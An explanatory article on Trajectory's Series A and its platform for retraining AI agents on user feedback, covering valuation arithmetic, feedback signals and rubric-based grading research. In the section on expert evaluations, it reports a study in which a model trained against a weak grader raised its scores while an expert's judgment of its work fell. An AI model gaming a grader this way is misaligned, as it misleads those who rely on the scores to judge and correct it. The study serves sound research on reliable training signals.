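# Trajectory's $45 million Series A and its platform for post-training AI models on user feedback

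## What does Trajectory do, and what did its investors pay for?

Trajectory is a San Francisco startup that sells tools for retraining AI models on feedback from a company's own users. On 2 November 2026 it announced a $45 million Series A (usually a startup's first sizeable investment round after its initial "seed" money) at a $300 million valuation. Sequoia Capital led the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia, Bessemer Venture Partners and Bain Capital Ventures took part, according to Bipsiq's *Trajectory Raises $45 Million in Series A Led by Sequoia* (2026). The company, which had about 18 employees, presented its platform and opened a waitlist for it the same day.

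Trajectory's product responds to a common complaint that a language model's abilities are fixed after training, so it is liable to repeat a mistake however often people correct it. In *Continual Learning*, a talk at a Sequoia event, Trajectory co-founder Arjun Karanam compared today's models to the mathematician Terence Tao on his first day at an accounting firm, brilliant but probably not the best accountant there. Karanam calls what is missing the "experience gap". Trajectory claims that the experience already exists in records of what agents did and how people reacted, and that most companies throw it away.

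### What there is to change in an AI agent

Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent for first drafts. A lawyer gives it a commercial lease with three later amendments and asks for a memo on when the tenant can end the lease. The agent searches the files, reads parts of them and writes the memo, but misses that the second amendment moved the notice deadline. The lawyer fixes the date, rewrites the conclusion and sends the memo. In most products, the correction is saved only in that memo, and the next week the agent overlooks an amendment in another lease. Trajectory wants to capture the correction and use it to change the agent, which could be done in several ways.

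The core of Trajectory's platform is a language model, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk by Trajectory's chief executive, Ronak Malde, mentions experiments on models with 120 billion, 500 billion and a trillion weights. In pre-training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word. The resulting model can continue a lease in convincing legal language, but it has no particular tendency to do what a lawyer asks.

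Post-training is the further training a model gets after its initial training. *Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline* (Sharon Zhou, 2026) lists the key pieces of the ChatGPT pipeline as supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. A reward model is a separate model that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and PPO is an algorithm that adjusts the original model to score well with the reward model. Many more methods have been developed since. TRL, a free software library for post-training, now implements more than 75, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), so the phrase "post-training platform" doesn't specify which methods a product uses.

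The right method depends on what is wrong with the model. *Own Your Intelligence*, Sequoia's guide for companies considering training their own models, gives a rule of thumb from Lin Qiao of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for open models. If the model lacks facts, Qiao suggests supplying them in its input rather than changing its weights. She suggests supervised fine-tuning for problems with format or behaviour, training on preferences for matters of taste, and reinforcement learning for specialised tasks. If the model is only slow or expensive, she suggests training a smaller one to copy it.

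Reinforcement learning is the method closest to Trajectory's own research. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. An attempt at the lease memo would tend to score higher if the model opened all three amendments before writing than if it stopped at the first. After enough scored attempts on different leases, the model should check amendments more often, even though no one wrote a rule telling it to.

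Scoring the model's work is the weak point. According to WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, code either runs or it doesn't, while some other industries define success much more loosely. A computer can't test a memo by running it. Many reinforcement learning methods also need several attempts at the same task, but the lawyer asked for the memo only once. In November, Trajectory released two research previews aimed at these problems: Continual Grading, which generates grading criteria from examples of experts' evaluations, and GS1, an algorithm that trains on single attempts.

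All of this requires access to the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on rented machines and alter them. With a closed model, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, the customer sends in text and gets text back, and can change the model only as far as its developer allows. Trajectory therefore starts its customers on an open-weight model. It also helps customers tune the software around closed models to make them more accurate or cheaper to run, according to a company profile by AI Engineer.

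That surrounding software is called the harness. Sequoia divides an agent into a model, the context it receives and a harness, which handles things like search, tools, memory and failed steps. In the law firm's case, the model can open files only through the harness. The fault may also be in the harness. If the search tool returned only the original lease, the right fix is to make it return the amendments too, not to retrain the model.

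To tell which it was, someone needs the trace, the full record of the job: the model's input, its tool calls and their results, the draft, and what the lawyer then edited, undid or asked for again. Another word for a trace is a trajectory, which is presumably where the company got its name. Karanam complained that many companies record an agent's main actions but discard the tool calls and the work of any subordinate agents. A trace with those gaps would show that the memo had the wrong date but not why. There is also nothing to learn from a tool that returns only "Done" after writing to a database, because neither the agent nor anyone training it can see what the tool wrote.

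Karanam would train only some of the lessons from good traces into the model. A tool call that keeps failing is relevant to everybody, so he would train the fix into the weights. If one user never wants the agent to use a subagent, that preference belongs in that user's context. The fact that a company has left the stock exchange should also stay outside the model, where the harness can supply it. By the same logic, the habit of checking amendments could be trained into the weights, but the notice deadline in this one lease should stay out of them. Trajectory would like to automate the sorting, so that customers think about it no more than computer users think about where a file sits on the disk. Karanam described this as a solvable scientific problem, which implies that it isn't solved yet.

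### How continual the learning is

Trajectory calls its work continual learning. Karanam joked that six researchers would give seven definitions of the term. Purists use it to mean that a model's weights adapt in real time, from single experiences, roughly as a person's brain does. Trajectory uses it more loosely, to mean improving the whole system, model and harness together, from its use after release.

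According to WIRED, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued at a major conference in December 2025 that continual learning is essential for building superintelligent agents. Trajectory's product was more modest when it launched in May 2026. WIRED objected that the models updated about once a week and stayed static in between. Michael Elabd, the third founder, replied that the company was just getting started and was aiming for daily updates, then perhaps hourly ones, or one after every interaction.

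Malde was more candid than the marketing when asked after his talk whether the learning could happen in real time. He called the present stage "pseudo-continual learning", in which data comes in through use, but training still runs in offline batches and somebody then uploads the new model. He said the end-to-end solution was still far away. Part of the difficulty is coordination. If ten thousand jobs are running through a product at once, a trace may reach the training process after the model that produced it has been replaced, so it records the behavior of a different model from the one now in use.

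Weekly retraining is still useful. A law firm whose agent stops missing amendments by next Monday has most of what it wanted, and probably wouldn't care whether the change took a week or a second. But the difference matters to investors. The existing system collects feedback and retrains models on it at intervals. A model that learns from each interaction as it happens is a research goal, and investors have bought a stake in it with no assurance that Trajectory will reach it first, or at all.

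### Founders, launch and customers

The three founders are Stanford alumni who had encountered this kind of work in earlier jobs. Malde was a researcher at Windsurf, an AI coding startup, where he worked on expanding the research team and training its model SWE-1. In 2025 Google hired Windsurf's top talent in a $2.4 billion deal, and WIRED reports that Malde was one of only a handful of employees who went to Google DeepMind as a result. According to AI Engineer's account of his talk, the deal covered hiring and licensing, not the purchase of Windsurf itself, and Malde gave up pay connected with it to start Trajectory. Karanam was an AI researcher at Apple, where he worked on the Vision Pro headset and, by his own account, on how to learn from users' data without exposing it. Elabd came from Google DeepMind's robotics division.

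Trajectory's pitch draws heavily on Malde's time in coding tools. He told WIRED that leading coding products, including Cursor, were already retraining their models on how people used them and regularly shipping the improvements, and that this was a core reason for their rapid growth. Trajectory is meant to let everyone else do the same. But coding is the field where output is easiest to score, and that may explain the products' success more than the retraining does. The bet is still reasonable, and Malde is one of the few people who had seen such a product from the inside.

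The company launched publicly on 27 May 2026 with 11 researchers and engineers, some of whom had worked at OpenAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Chowdhry (2026), in *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*, described it as both a research lab and a product company. MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* quoted Elabd's summary of the research side: "can AI systems improve in response to real-world experience?"

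Five customers or partners recur in the coverage. All are AI companies themselves:

- Harvey makes AI agents for lawyers, and Rogo does the same for finance. Trajectory works with both on post-training models.
- Decagon builds customer support agents. In WIRED's example, a shopper tries to return something and the agent passes the query to a human; Trajectory logs the failure and uses it, with others like it, to retrain the model as often as every week.
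- Clay sells software for sales teams.
- Mercor, which builds practice tasks for training AI, also made APEX-Agents, a test on which Malde has reported results for one of Trajectory's methods. It is therefore something between a customer and a supplier.

These relationships vary in depth more than the list of names suggests. Two statements on Trajectory's homepage, *The Platform for Continual Learning*, are about research. Clay's chief executive, Kareem Amin, said that Clay was "testing a model" and had seen examples of it learning from its mistakes, and he called continual learning a research direction for Clay's roadmap. A customer service company described its collaboration as an effort to measure how well a post-trained model can be steered from one client's requirements to another's. AI Engineer's write-up listed Harvey, Decagon and Rogo as early-access companies. Firms that know the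 technology well are interested, but an early-access partner that is testing a model may be paying little or nothing for it.

In November, Trajectory opened a waitlist for a self-service version. Malde describes the platform as a loop that takes in traces from real use, optimises the system and deploys the result, all overseen from one control panel. Karanam had shown a beta at Sequoia's event. A user imports a set of test tasks, starts a training run, compares the new model with the old one and deploys the better one. Post-training normally involves dozens of settings that researchers adjust by intuition, but in the beta an AI agent handles most of them. Karanam said the human work takes about 15 minutes, not counting the training itself.

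According to *One Year of Tinker* (2026) by Thinking Machines Lab, which offers a competing service, post-training a model before such services existed required an infrastructure team and a supply of graphics chips, as well as setting up software and debugging failed runs.

Karanam gave some reason to doubt the 15-minute figure, though. He said Trajectory usually starts by auditing a new customer's traces, tests, harness and models, and mostly finds "a lot of work to be done", which it then helps to do. The founders say they don't want to be consultants, and Elabd told WIRED that the goal is a product that spares companies from needing in-house engineers to keep fixing their AI systems. But if most customers need weeks of preparation before the 15 minutes begin, Trajectory will for a while be selling its engineers' time along with its software, and a staff of 18 can help only a limited number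 of customers at once. The companies on the waitlist will be a better test of the figure than the five partners, who were unusually well prepared.

### The two rounds and the arithmetic of the price

Trajectory raised its money in two rounds. When it launched in May, it announced a $15 million seed round at a post-money valuation of $115 million. The venture capital firm Conviction led the round, and Bessemer, Radical Ventures and BoxGroup joined it. Two computer scientists, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, also invested as individuals. In August the technology news site The Information reported the second round as $40 million at a post-money valuation of $300 million, led by Sequoia. AI Engineer's profile of Trajectory and the company's page on the jobs site Simplify give the same figures. The November announcement gave the same lead investor and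 valuation but put the amount at $45 million.

| | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, announced in May 2026 (WIRED) | $15 million | $115 million post-money | Conviction | 13.0% |
| Series A, as reported in August (AI Engineer) | $40 million | $300 million post-money | Sequoia | 13.3% |
| Series A, as announced in November (Bipsiq) | $45 million | $300 million | Sequoia | 15.0%, if post-money |

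The November announcement largely confirmed a round that the technology press had already reported. Only the platform, the research previews and an additional $5 million were new. The extra money may have come from a late investor, or the August figure may have been imprecise. Including the seed round, the company has raised $60 million.

"Post-money" means that the valuation includes the cash that has just come in; "pre-money" leaves it out. The distinction decides how much of the company the investors got. If $300 million is the post-money figure, as the August report had it, then the new investors' share is

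45 / 300 = 15%,

and the company without their cash was worth 300 − 45 = $255 million. If it is pre-money, the total comes to $345 million and the share falls to about 13%. Bipsiq gives the valuation without specifying which, but the August report did specify, and the figure has not moved since, so 15% is the better guess.

To see how far the price rose between the rounds, the right comparison is between the value just after the seed money went in and the value just before the Series A money did, since in between the company sold no new shares in a priced round that anyone has reported. That gives

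255 / 115 ≈ 2.2.

The seed investors' $15 million was worth about $33 million on paper, minus the effect of any new shares the company set aside for employees. The August report came less than three months after the launch, although the seed round may well have closed some time before Trajectory announced it.

If The Information reported the terms correctly, investors had agreed on a $300 million valuation by the summer, before Trajectory opened its platform to a waitlist in November. They could base that price only on the founders, a handful of early customers, some research and, at most, a beta.

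Trajectory's valuation looks ordinary for its year and field. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sail Research, which builds systems for running long-working agents, had raised $80 million in seed and Series A money at a $450 million valuation. Kleiner Perkins led the Series A, and Sequoia took part. Sail's valuation was 5.6 times the total it had raised, compared with 5 times for Trajectory. Trajectory's valuation also comes to about $16.7 million for each of its roughly 18 employees, but this figure is less informative because investors don't value a company this young by its headcount. Headcount might matter if a large AI laboratory one day paid to hire the whole team, as Google did with part of Windsurf's.

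Too few figures are public to judge whether the year's standards are sensible. Trajectory has not disclosed its revenue, its margins or how many of its customers pay. Margins could be a problem, since training large models takes a lot of expensive computing. At a generous 30 times yearly revenue, a $300 million valuation would correspond to revenue of $10 million a year. Outsiders can't tell whether Trajectory earns that much or a tenth of it.

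The $300 million valuation probably also overstates what the company is worth, because it is calculated by multiplying the price investors paid per share by the total number of shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees get anything if the company is sold at a low price. Ordinary shares lack that protection, so they are worth less.

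### What each investor stands to gain

Sequoia has been unusually open about its reasoning. It held an event in San Francisco on what it calls owning your intelligence. In her opening remarks, *Own Your Intelligence*, Sonya Huang counted about 80 Sequoia portfolio founders and AI leaders in the room. Harvey spoke as a customer, and Trajectory, Mercor, Fireworks and LangChain (which makes tools for building agents) spoke as suppliers. In the guide that came out of the event, Sequoia argues that open-weight models are now close enough to the best closed ones that a company's own training no longer goes to waste with each new release, and that the tools for such training are now mature enough for a small team to use. Sequoia points out that Harvey does its research with seven people.

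If that is right, many software companies will want to train models, but few will want to build the infrastructure for it, which Trajectory sells. Sequoia can also introduce Trajectory to possible customers among the other companies it has invested in, though sales to those companies would be somewhat weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies with no shared investor. The guide is less promotional than one might expect. It recommends that readers keep using the big laboratories' models, and it warns that a company that owns its system takes on more work and may face a worse worst case.

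Bessemer invested in both rounds. By the second, it had been an investor for some months and could see accounts that outsiders can't, so its decision to buy more at over twice the price suggests that it presumably hadn't seen anything alarming. This is only mild evidence, because early backers often invest again simply to keep their share from shrinking. Bipsiq doesn't list Conviction among the second-round investors, but such lists are often incomplete. Bain Capital Ventures, which joined in the Series A, probably invested for the financial return. Several buyers split a 15% stake at a $300 million valuation, so Bain's portion would pay off well if Trajectory became a standard tool and cost a fund of its size little if it didn't.

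Nvidia is a different sort of shareholder because it can profit even if its shares in Trajectory never gain value. It makes most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and every company that retrains its own model needs time on such chips. Some of that demand would exist anyway, since a law firm using a closed model also uses chips. But Google runs its models largely on chips it designs itself, so a customer who leaves Google's model for an open one may well move the work to Nvidia's. A chipmaker is also better off with many mid-sized buyers than with a few giant ones that can afford to design their own chips.

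Nvidia also publishes the Nemotron open-weight models, which are among those Trajectory retrains. Trajectory announced on X that it had worked with Harvey on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which before post-training fully completed none of the legal tasks set aside for testing, and did better afterward. Such a result advertises Nvidia's models by giving companies a reason to start from Nemotron rather than the Chinese open models that Sequoia praises in its guide, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Nvidia's investment is therefore good evidence that Trajectory is useful to Nvidia, but weaker evidence that Trajectory is worth $300 million.

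## How does user feedback become a score that a model can be trained on?

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each attempt, but a lawyer who corrects the date in a lease memo hasn't given one. At Sequoia's event, Karanam described how Trajectory gets from such feedback to a score. The software captures the interaction, including what the user did afterwards, and extracts a "model spec" from it, which defines what the agent should do. The model then makes new attempts, which are scored on how closely they meet the spec. He presented this as research in progress. The hardest step is probably extracting the spec, which requires turning one person's reaction to one memo into a standard for other memos.

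### From a trace to a signal

The trace of the lease memo, with its tool calls and subagents, might run to a hundred entries. Developers can attach scores and labels to a trace. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends this because a graded trace helps explain why an agent succeeded or failed, which is hard to tell from the output alone. For the memo, labeling the search that returned only the original lease would be more useful than giving the finished document a low mark.

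The user's reaction goes into the same record, though customers control which data is used for training, according to *Trajectory*, AI Engineer's profile of the company.

Karanam called thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the obvious way to collect reactions, "incredibly noisy". He said people who use coding agents tend to accept everything the agent does, then find out five commits later (a commit is a saved batch of changes) that it broke something and undo it. The log still contains their approval of the discarded work, and training on that approval would make the same fault more likely. Similarly, a lawyer could give a thumbs up to a memo that reads well, then learn from the landlord's counsel a month later that it had the wrong deadline.

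Karanam would rather capture edits, undos and retries. People do these things to finish their own work, so they take some care over them, and an edit also shows which sentence was wrong. But somebody still has to interpret these actions. A lawyer may have rewritten a memo's conclusion because the client changed its mind, or because she likes shorter sentences. A memo with no edits may be perfect or unread. An undo on Thursday also has to be traced to the step on Monday that caused it.

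Whether a user's correction reaches the trace depends partly on how the customer builds its product. The lawyer's changes to the memo are recorded if she makes them in an editor inside the product, but not if she downloads the memo and fixes it in Word. Karanam therefore wants companies to design products that encourage people to make corrections as well as record them, which he thought was probably the most important of his requests about traces.

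Karanam divides feedback signals by whether they show what the right answer looks like. An insult, a thumbs down or an abandoned session shows only that something went wrong, so Trajectory knows to penalise the behaviour but doesn't necessarily know the correct answer. An edit, or a retry in which the agent gets to the correct solution, also shows the better version, and Karanam said Trajectory is very confident about the reward in those cases.

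| What the user or agent does | What it reveals | What training can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down, insult, abandoned session | Something went wrong | Make the attempt less likely; keep the task as a test |
| Undo with nothing put in its place | This piece of work was wrong | The same, but aimed at one step |
| Retry that succeeds | One route failed and another worked | Make the second route more likely than the first |
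| Edit | The faulty passage and a better one | Imitate the better passage, prefer it to the first, or derive a criterion from it |

A correction is much more valuable than a penalty. Suppose the agent has ten equally likely ways to write the paragraph on the deadline, and only one is right. A penalty that eliminates one wrong version and spreads its probability evenly over the rest raises the chance of the right one from 10% to about 11%. A correction shows which version is right. It can also serve as a hint during training, which is how Trajectory's own algorithm uses it.

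Failures without corrections can still help a company choose what to work on. Karanam wants companies to draw their tests from real traffic, including requests at the edge of what the product can do, because users who see an agent fail at something tend to stop asking for it. Sometimes a company can also find the missing correction elsewhere. When Decagon's support agent passes a shopper's return to a human, the handover shows only a failure, but if the product records how the human handled the return, the company also has an example of success.

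To score new attempts at an old task, the training system has to run the task again, which Karanam described as a pretty big infrastructure challenge. For the lease memo, the system would need the files as they were that day, the same search tool, and a way to stop the agent from emailing the client again. He also insists on grading through the harness that customers use. A model could learn to open all the amendments with a test version of the search tool and then fail to do so with the real one, which might list documents differently.

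### Where a lesson should go

Before training, the platform has to determine whether a lesson belongs in the model's weights. Karanam ranks feedback by how many people it applies to, so he would train the fix for a failing tool into the model but not one user's dislike of subagents. How long a lesson stays true seems to matter as much. If a delisted company returned to the stock exchange, an engineer could update a database entry in a second, but a model trained on the delisting would need more training to unlearn it.

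The case of the failing tool is less clear-cut than Karanam made it sound. If the agent is misusing a working tool, training is a good remedy, because the skill will be useful to every customer for as long as the tool exists. If the tool itself is faulty, someone should fix it. A model trained to work around the fault may keep doing so after the repair. Both problems would produce similar traces, with a long series of failed calls.

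Some preferences are shared within an organisation but not by all users. One law firm may want every memo to open with the answer, while another may want the facts first. Karanam expects preferences to be sorted separately for each firm, and perhaps even for each of a firm's clients. Such a rule could go into a written instruction or into model weights that only that firm uses.

A saved instruction can take effect on the agent's next task, whereas a change to the model's weights takes effect only after a training run. Updates can run either as offline batches or in real time, according to daily.dev's summary of a LangChain post.

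A person can also read an instruction and delete it if it is wrong. But an instruction takes up room in the model's input every time, and the agent may overlook it on a long task. It makes sense to try most lessons as instructions first and train the model only on those that keep coming up.

Changing both at once makes improvements hard to attribute. If an engineer adds an instruction to check for amendments in the same week that the model learns to do so through training, and the memos improve, nobody can tell which change was responsible or whether the instruction is safe to remove. Asked about this after his talk, Malde called it a harder question than improving the harness alone. Trajectory was exploring it with customers, but AI Engineer records no results.

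### Scoring work that has no single right answer

Say the lesson does belong in the weights, and the system can run the lease task again. Each new memo will differ from the lawyer's corrected version in hundreds of ways, most of them harmless, so comparing the texts word by word would be useless. The usual solution is a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks one at a time. For the lease memo it might read:

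1. The memo identifies the clause that lets the tenant end the lease early.
2. It gives the notice deadline as the second amendment changed it.
3. It states the fee for leaving early.
4. It lists the conditions the tenant must meet first, such as paying all rent due.
5. It cites a document and paragraph for each point.
6. It opens with a direct answer.

The second criterion comes directly from the lawyer's edit. The others need another source, because she had no reason to change the parts that were right.

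To turn the six verdicts into one number, the simplest rule is to take the fraction of criteria met. If some matter more than others, each criterion *i* gets a weight *wᵢ*, and with *sᵢ* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score is

score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

A stricter rule gives 1 to a memo that meets every criterion and 0 to all others. Here are three attempts scored under each rule. The weighted rule gives the deadline five points and each other criterion one point.

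| Attempt | Criteria missed | Fraction | Weighted | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deadline | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0 |
| B | Citations, direct answer | 4/6 = 0.67 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0 |
| C | None | 6/6 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 1 |

A scores higher than B by the plain fraction, even though A could make the client lose its right to leave and B is only annoying to read. Weighting the criteria fixes that if whoever chose the weights knew which criterion was the dangerous one. All-or-nothing scoring treats A and B as equal failures. This is defensible for legal work, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark reports results this way, but it works poorly early in training. If every attempt scores 0, an algorithm that learns from the differences between attempts has nothing to learn from.

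The strict rule also exaggerates changes in both directions. If a model meets each of the six criteria 80% of the time, and the criteria are independent, its average fraction is 0.80 and it produces a perfect memo 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. At 90% per criterion, the average fraction rises to 0.90, while the rate of perfect memos roughly doubles to 53%. Grader errors compound in the same way. A grader that judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time would pass a flawless memo only about 74% of the time.

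Researchers at RAND compared five ways to set up a model as a grader, including giving it a single rubric and breaking the rubric into separate criteria. They tested each method with five language models on four sets of work that experts had already graded, from persuasive essays to answers about biology, and measured how far the models' grades were from the experts'. A company that trains on rubric scores would want to measure this for its own kind of work, because the model it trains will learn the grader's systematic errors.

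Research on training against rubrics is fairly encouraging. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores as the reward for reinforcement learning in medicine and science. According to the summary by Yang, Chen and colleagues in *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), the models did better than those trained on a grader's overall rating, whether or not the grader had a reference answer to compare with. Gunjal and colleagues' work also supports the convenient assumption that rubrics generated from reference answers are about as informative as rubrics written by experts. But that evidence comes from fields with unusually clean reference answers, as Yang and colleagues point out, whereas in law two good lawyers may advise the same tenant differently.

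Another weakness of a fixed rubric is that a model can get worse during training at anything the rubric leaves out. A forty-page memo that no client would finish could still meet all six criteria above. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tries to repair rubrics during training. A language model compares two responses to the same task and uses the differences to suggest new criteria, which are added to the existing list. The paper's central observation is that models come up with new criteria more easily from a pair of responses than from a single one. The researchers built two datasets for this work, one of expert scientific uses and one of general requests, and also evaluated the method on public benchmarks outside the training material.

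This finding is useful for a platform that learns from corrections, because every edit produces a pair of versions. By comparing the agent's memo with the lawyer's version, a model could detect the changed deadline and generate the second criterion without anyone writing it. It might also generate "uses shorter sentences", and somebody would have to decide whether that is a standard or just this lawyer's taste.

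### Rubrics against lawyers' comparisons

*JUDGMENTBENCH* tested whether rubrics capture what experts mean by good work on legal tasks. Harvey, one of Trajectory's partners, supplied the tasks and rubrics, and a Harvey employee co-wrote the paper. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from Harvey's private BigLaw Bench, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

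The researchers needed work whose quality they knew in advance, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 do every task at three levels, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. Then 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the results. For about half of their tasks, the lawyers scored the three outputs with the rubric. For the rest, they saw the outputs in pairs and picked the better one. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

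When comparing pairs, the lawyers chose the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favored the higher level 54.2% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgment versus 4.73 minutes for rubric scoring.

Yang and colleagues also pooled all the judgments on each task into a single ranking of the three levels and measured its rank correlation with the intended order. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 for a complete reversal. It averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. This gap is much wider than the one between 67% and 54%, although both come from the same judgments, because pooling magnifies differences in accuracy. The 1,530 comparisons work out at 17 for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 lawyers independently pick the better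 output with probability 0.669, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if the probability is 0.542.

A product usually gets one opinion on a memo, from whoever asked for the work, rather than 17. By this study's standard, a single lawyer's preference is right about two-thirds of the time. To approach the accuracy of the pooled rankings, Trajectory would have to pool reactions across many similar tasks. This is easier when a customer has thousands of users than when it has fifty.

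The result is less damaging to rubrics than it first appears. Among the constructed outputs, the better ones tended to be longer, and people tend to prefer longer answers. The researchers therefore collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which output was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the overall win rate for comparisons to roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%, though length may have helped the rubric scores as well. Some of the preference for length is surely justified, because a memo that covers more of the awkward cases will be longer, and the study can't separate that coverage from padding.

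The rubrics may also have measured something other than the differences between levels. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A rubric that checks whether a memo mentions the indemnity cap won't register that one memo reasons about the cap better than another. Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics for the tasks, without knowing the six respects in which Claude would later be excellent or intermediate. A different set of rubrics might have captured those differences better.

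A training system would have to use model graders, since no firm can have lawyers judge every attempt. All eight model graders that Yang and colleagues tried also had a higher win rate with comparisons than with rubrics. But their agreement with the lawyers was weak. The correlation between GPT-5.4's rankings and the lawyers' was 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the lawyers better, at 0.611 and 0.242.

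None of this involved training a model, so it doesn't show whether comparisons would make a better reward. Rubrics still have the practical advantage that customers can read them. If the agent starts behaving oddly after an update, an engineer can look for the criterion that encouraged it, which isn't possible with a large set of preferences.

### How many expert evaluations training needs

Comparisons and scores both leave out the reasons for a judgment. In his conference talk, Malde compared a single score to a grade of 87 out of 100 on an essay, with no comments showing which paragraph was weak. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to measure how much such comments help.

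Two models were trained on work that a computer can't check. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, assessing each piece in detail and then scoring it. Claude Opus 4.1 did this for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. Training directly on these scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and took on the order of 100,000 assessments.

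Human experts could not provide that many assessments, so Ye and Benton had the expert assess far fewer pieces and used its comments to improve a weaker grader, which scored the rest. In most versions, they also got new assessments from the expert as training progressed, because a model soon learns to get high scores from a weak grader in ways the expert rates poorly. They measured how much of the full improvement this recovered.

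| How the weaker grader learned | Stories: share recovered | Research plans: share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't; it used the expert's basic grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| From a rubric based on the expert's assessments | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on the assessments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

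Fine-tuning the grader worked much better than giving it a rubric. For the research plans, the rubric did no better than the basic instructions, perhaps because Haiku 4.5 already graded well enough that written guidance added little.

The comments mattered more than the scores. For the stories, Ye and Benton trained one grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the fine-tuned version that had the most. Within 200 training steps of every update, the writing model's score was rising while the expert's opinion of the stories fell. Graders that learned from only the comments did as well as graders that had both. This is useful for anyone collecting user feedback, because people at work explain what is wrong more readily than they give scores.

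But even the reduced numbers are large. The lightest fine-tuning set-up for the stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 in each later round. Lawyers needed 4.73 minutes to score one output with a rubric, so 3,000 assessments would take them about 237 hours. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, depending on where they recruited them, so the first batch would cost roughly $30,000 to $240,000. Written comments would presumably take longer than ticking off criteria. Harvey could afford that for an important type of work. A smaller customer would have to rely on the corrections its users make anyway, which are free but much less detailed than Opus's essays.

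The expert was also a language model, which is more consistent than a group of lawyers and doesn't get bored after 2,000 assessments. Human experts might well need to provide more assessments to teach a grader the same amount. Ye and Benton acknowledge this simplification. They also ran only one or two training runs per method, on two kinds of task.

### Continual Grading

Trajectory addresses the shortage of experts with Continual Grading, which uses experts' past evaluations to generate criteria for tasks they haven't seen. For instance, a firm's partners might mark up some lease memos, and the system might detect that they always check whether a figure comes from the latest version of a document. When somebody then asks the agent to summarise a supply contract, the rubric for that task would include a similar check. This would help with a problem Karanam raised in his talk, that Trajectory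 often can't assume a new customer has any tests.

A prospective customer would want to know how many examples Continual Grading needs, how often its criteria agree with the experts, and how a model behaves after training on those criteria. No outside group has yet published a test that would answer these questions. The research on rubrics is about other systems, so it can't answer them, but it gives some idea of what to expect.

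The closest published method to Trajectory's is the rubric method in Ye and Benton's experiments. A strong model wrote a rubric after reading ten pieces of work, the expert's assessments of them, and the weaker grader's own attempts to grade them. For the stories, rewriting the rubric during training helped the first time but added little after that. Ye and Benton suspect that once a model has adapted to a grader, changing the grader's instructions becomes less and less effective at correcting the grader's judgment. They also tried writing separate rubrics for each task, which is nearer to what Trajectory describes, and saw minimal improvement in the stories and none in the research plans. Trajectory may have found a better method, and its graders may be much stronger than an 8-billion-weight model. But any good language model can generate plausible criteria from expert examples, and these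 results suggest that plausible criteria are not enough.

A fair test would use kinds of task that the examples didn't cover and experts who hadn't supplied any examples. The experts would compare pairs of outputs without knowing where they came from, and the researchers would count how often the generated criteria favoured the same output as the experts. A grader wouldn't need to agree perfectly, and one that agreed with lawyers about as often as they agree with each other would be doing well. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers had generally seen different versions of the outputs.

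The result would mean little without baselines to compare it with. One should be a rubric that an expert wrote for the same task, since the aim is to replace that expert. Another should be a good model with a one-line instruction to grade the memo, because a similar baseline did as well as the rubrics in the research-plan experiment. A third could be the same model with the experts' examples in its prompt, to test whether turning them into criteria helps. The test should also repeat the comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, because a system that needs 1,000 for each type of task would save experts much less time.

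Researchers can also test criteria one at a time. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model write good responses that violate a criterion, then edit them to satisfy it, and check whether the edits improve them. If they don't, the criterion is probably unnecessary. Unnecessary criteria cost money to check and dilute the ones that matter. The method needs no training run, so researchers can drop a criterion such as "uses shorter sentences" before training a model on it.

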